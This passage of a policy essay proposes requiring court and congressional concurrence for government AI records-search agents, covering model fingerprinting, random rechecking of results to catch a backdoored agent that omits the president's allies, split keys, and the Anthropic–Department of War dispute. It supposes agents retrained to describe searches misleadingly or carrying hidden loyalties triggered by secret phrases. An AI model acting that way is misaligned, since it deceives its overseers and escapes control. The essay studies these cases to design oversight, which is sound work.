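If the executive and a court issue opposite orders, the agent should obey the court's order to stop, however many approvals it has. If two courts disagree, the agent should follow the order that permits less until a higher court settles the matter, because a delayed search usually does less harm than an unlawful one.

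### Replacing the agent

Suppose the judges refuse the mortgage search. The department could give the same task to another agent that doesn't ask for approval, or retrain the first one to describe its searches misleadingly. Raising the threshold would not help, because the new agent would not consult the judges even if the law required every federal judge to agree. Changing or replacing the agent therefore needs the same concurrence as its most intrusive acts.

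For this to work, the records systems must recognize the approved agent, which they can do with a fingerprint, a number computed by applying a hash function to the agent's files. The fingerprint must cover the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its list of data sources, because changing any of these can change what the agent does. One sentence added to the instructions could make it leave out the president's supporters. If the agent keeps notes from earlier work, the system should erase them between searches, or the agent will drift from the approved version.

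O'Keefe suggests that the law approving an agent could permit some changes, such as security fixes and interface improvements, and forbid others, such as adapting it for riskier work. If the department alone decides which category a change belongs to, it can describe retraining as a security fix. Under the draft, every application includes the fingerprint of the agent that will run the search, and the judges refuse the application if the department hasn't shown that this version is within the law. The judges decide this as part of a real application, so they are not giving an abstract opinion about software.

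Judges are not AI specialists. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office with its own experts, divided between majority and minority party staff, to help Congress assess these systems. The same office could test each altered version and send its findings to the judges. It should not have a vote, because the Constitution limits what Congress can delegate to a part of itself.

Tests may miss a hidden loyalty, particularly one that only a secret phrase activates. The results of a search are easier to check. Suppose the agent secretly leaves 50 of the president's allies off the list of mortgage suspects, and ordinary database software independently applies the same income test to a random tenth of the population. The chance that this sample includes at least one of the missing allies is

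$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

For a test this simple, ordinary software could replace the agent. When deciding whether someone is a suspect takes more judgment, people would have to recheck the sample by hand, so it would be smaller and less likely to reveal the omissions.

The hardest problem is that the executive also runs the records systems, so it could replace the software that checks fingerprints just as it could replace the agent. One way to make this harder is to give the agent copies of the records in which each agency uses different code numbers for the same people. Matching the codes would require a secret key, split between the Justice Department and the court so that both must take part. An agent without the court's share could not easily tell which of its millions of records belonged to the same person.

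The agencies would still have their original files, because the tax authority cannot collect taxes from people it knows only by code numbers. A president could order the agencies to copy everything into a new system, but this would involve staff at several of them. Each person would risk prosecution under O'Keefe's proposal, although the president could pardon them for federal crimes, so the rule still relies on officials who can refuse. It is stronger if the government keeps enough people in charge of the original records that nobody can copy them all quietly.

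### The vendor as an unofficial approver

The company that supplies an agent may also be able to stop the government from using it. Anthropic tried to set such limits for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

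Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept a similar term, and it refused. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using them.

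Two courts ruled differently on whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she considered it unlawful retaliation. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

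On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

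Anthropic's contract terms worked like a veto over whole categories of use. The company did not review individual operations, and whether it could have interfered with one became a central question in the case. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no ability to "access, alter, or shut down" a model running inside the government's secure systems, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The appeals court asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. According to an Anthropic filing quoted by Law&Crime, the government then dropped its claim that the company had an "operational veto" over deployed models. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build in limits beforehand that the department's tests would miss.

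Whatever the truth about Anthropic, any vendor that can alter a model before delivery has a lot of power. A vendor that supplied the records agent could not only block searches but also make the agent ignore the vendor's friends. The fingerprint and the rechecking of results are therefore needed to guard against the vendor as well as the executive. Buying models from several companies would also help.

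A vendor is also a poor substitute for a court because the executive can replace it, and another supplier may accept the terms it refused. The 180-day deadline suggests how long the government thought replacement would take. The conservative think tank AFPI, which filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company can decline the government's business. But it objects to giving a company a "private veto over lawful operations" and argues that people accountable to the public should set the terms of war. This is a strong argument against letting a vendor decide how the military operates after the sale.

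The argument has less force against a concurrence rule, under which Congress and the courts would set the limits. The rule would also help settle who decides what is lawful, which a phrase like "any lawful use" leaves open. If the records agent amounted to mass surveillance of Americans, a judge could rule that it did, and neither Anthropic nor Hegseth would make the final decision.

The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on the agent's refusals, which nobody can fully predict. A judge, by contrast, refuses before the search starts and gives reasons, and the department can appeal.

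### Where the comparison with computers fails

In a Byzantine system, a computer that gives a different answer from the honest ones must be faulty. But honest judges can read the same file and disagree about the law, as the appeals court did in Anthropic's case, so a designer can't reliably tell from a dissent which judges are corrupt. A high threshold makes it harder for corrupt judges to approve a search, but it doesn't stop honest judges from making mistakes. Legal systems deal with those through appeals.

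The authorities also have very different powers. The executive runs the databases, commands the police and employs the marshals who enforce federal court orders. A captured judge can approve a bad search or obstruct a good one, but a captured executive might ignore the judge, so the draft puts most of its protections around the executive. The formulas count each approver equally and treat the capture of any one as equally bad, so changing k would not have revealed the need for these protections.

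A court's order also can't be treated as one vote among several. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the executive and Congress could outvote a court that had found a search unconstitutional. American law doesn't allow that, although it would be a sensible way to handle one faulty computer out of three if the other two were reliable. The rule therefore has to require the judges' approval wherever it involves a legal question, and a court's order to stop has to override the vote count. This gives captured judges more power to block than a balanced threshold would, and the main remedy is an appeal.

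### Objections to the rule

O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection to their proposal may be that it would slow government adoption of AI. Citizens would wait longer for better services, and foreign governments might adopt AI faster. Requiring concurrence on each act would add further delay.

The number of judges needed for the records agent looks manageable. Suppose the agent carries out 3,000 searches for unknown suspects each year, more than twice the number of applications that the American surveillance court handled in 2018. If three judges each spend two hours on every search, the reviews would take 18,000 hours a year, or about eleven full-time judges. Requiring judges' approval would be much harder to justify for an agent that defends government computers against attacks, because it may need to act within seconds. That agent should instead have limits approved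 in advance and a review afterward.

Congress could be a worse bottleneck. O'Keefe acknowledges that gridlock might damage the government's ability to function, but argues that automating the executive without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous. The argument is persuasive for agents that can search, prosecute or imprison people, since human staff can keep doing that work if Congress does nothing. It is much less persuasive for ordinary administration, and O'Keefe would exempt much of the government's work. An approval that expires could also give a small group of legislators leverage over an agent that had become essential, so Congress should set the expiry date well before agencies dismiss the staff who did the job.

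Another objection is that judges could block a policy that voters had chosen. The draft limits them to the legal question, just as the proposal for certifying a nuclear first strike limits the attorney general. Elected officials decide whether the agent can exist and what legal test its searches must meet. Judges might still let politics into their legal rulings, which is one more reason to draw three at random and to publish as much of their reasoning as secrecy allows.

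The most practical objection may be that officials would avoid the rule by splitting a large search into small ones, like the payments kept below $10,000 in the earlier example. The draft has no exemption for small searches, but officials would probably ask for one to save time. If one is added, its limit should apply to the total number of people searched in a year across all agents and agencies.

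Officials could also divide the search by type of data. The tax authority could score everyone for suspicious income, and the housing department could score everyone for suspicious mortgages. An agent that combined the scores would produce much the same list of suspects without joining the underlying records. The rule should therefore require the judges' approval for any list of named suspects that draws on information from more than one agency, however the agent produced it.

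This definition would also cover some routine work, such as comparing pension payments with death records to find people who are collecting a dead relative's pension. Congress could exempt specific comparisons by law and limit what officials can do with the results. Officials could hide a larger search inside any exemption, so each one should expire unless Congress renews it.
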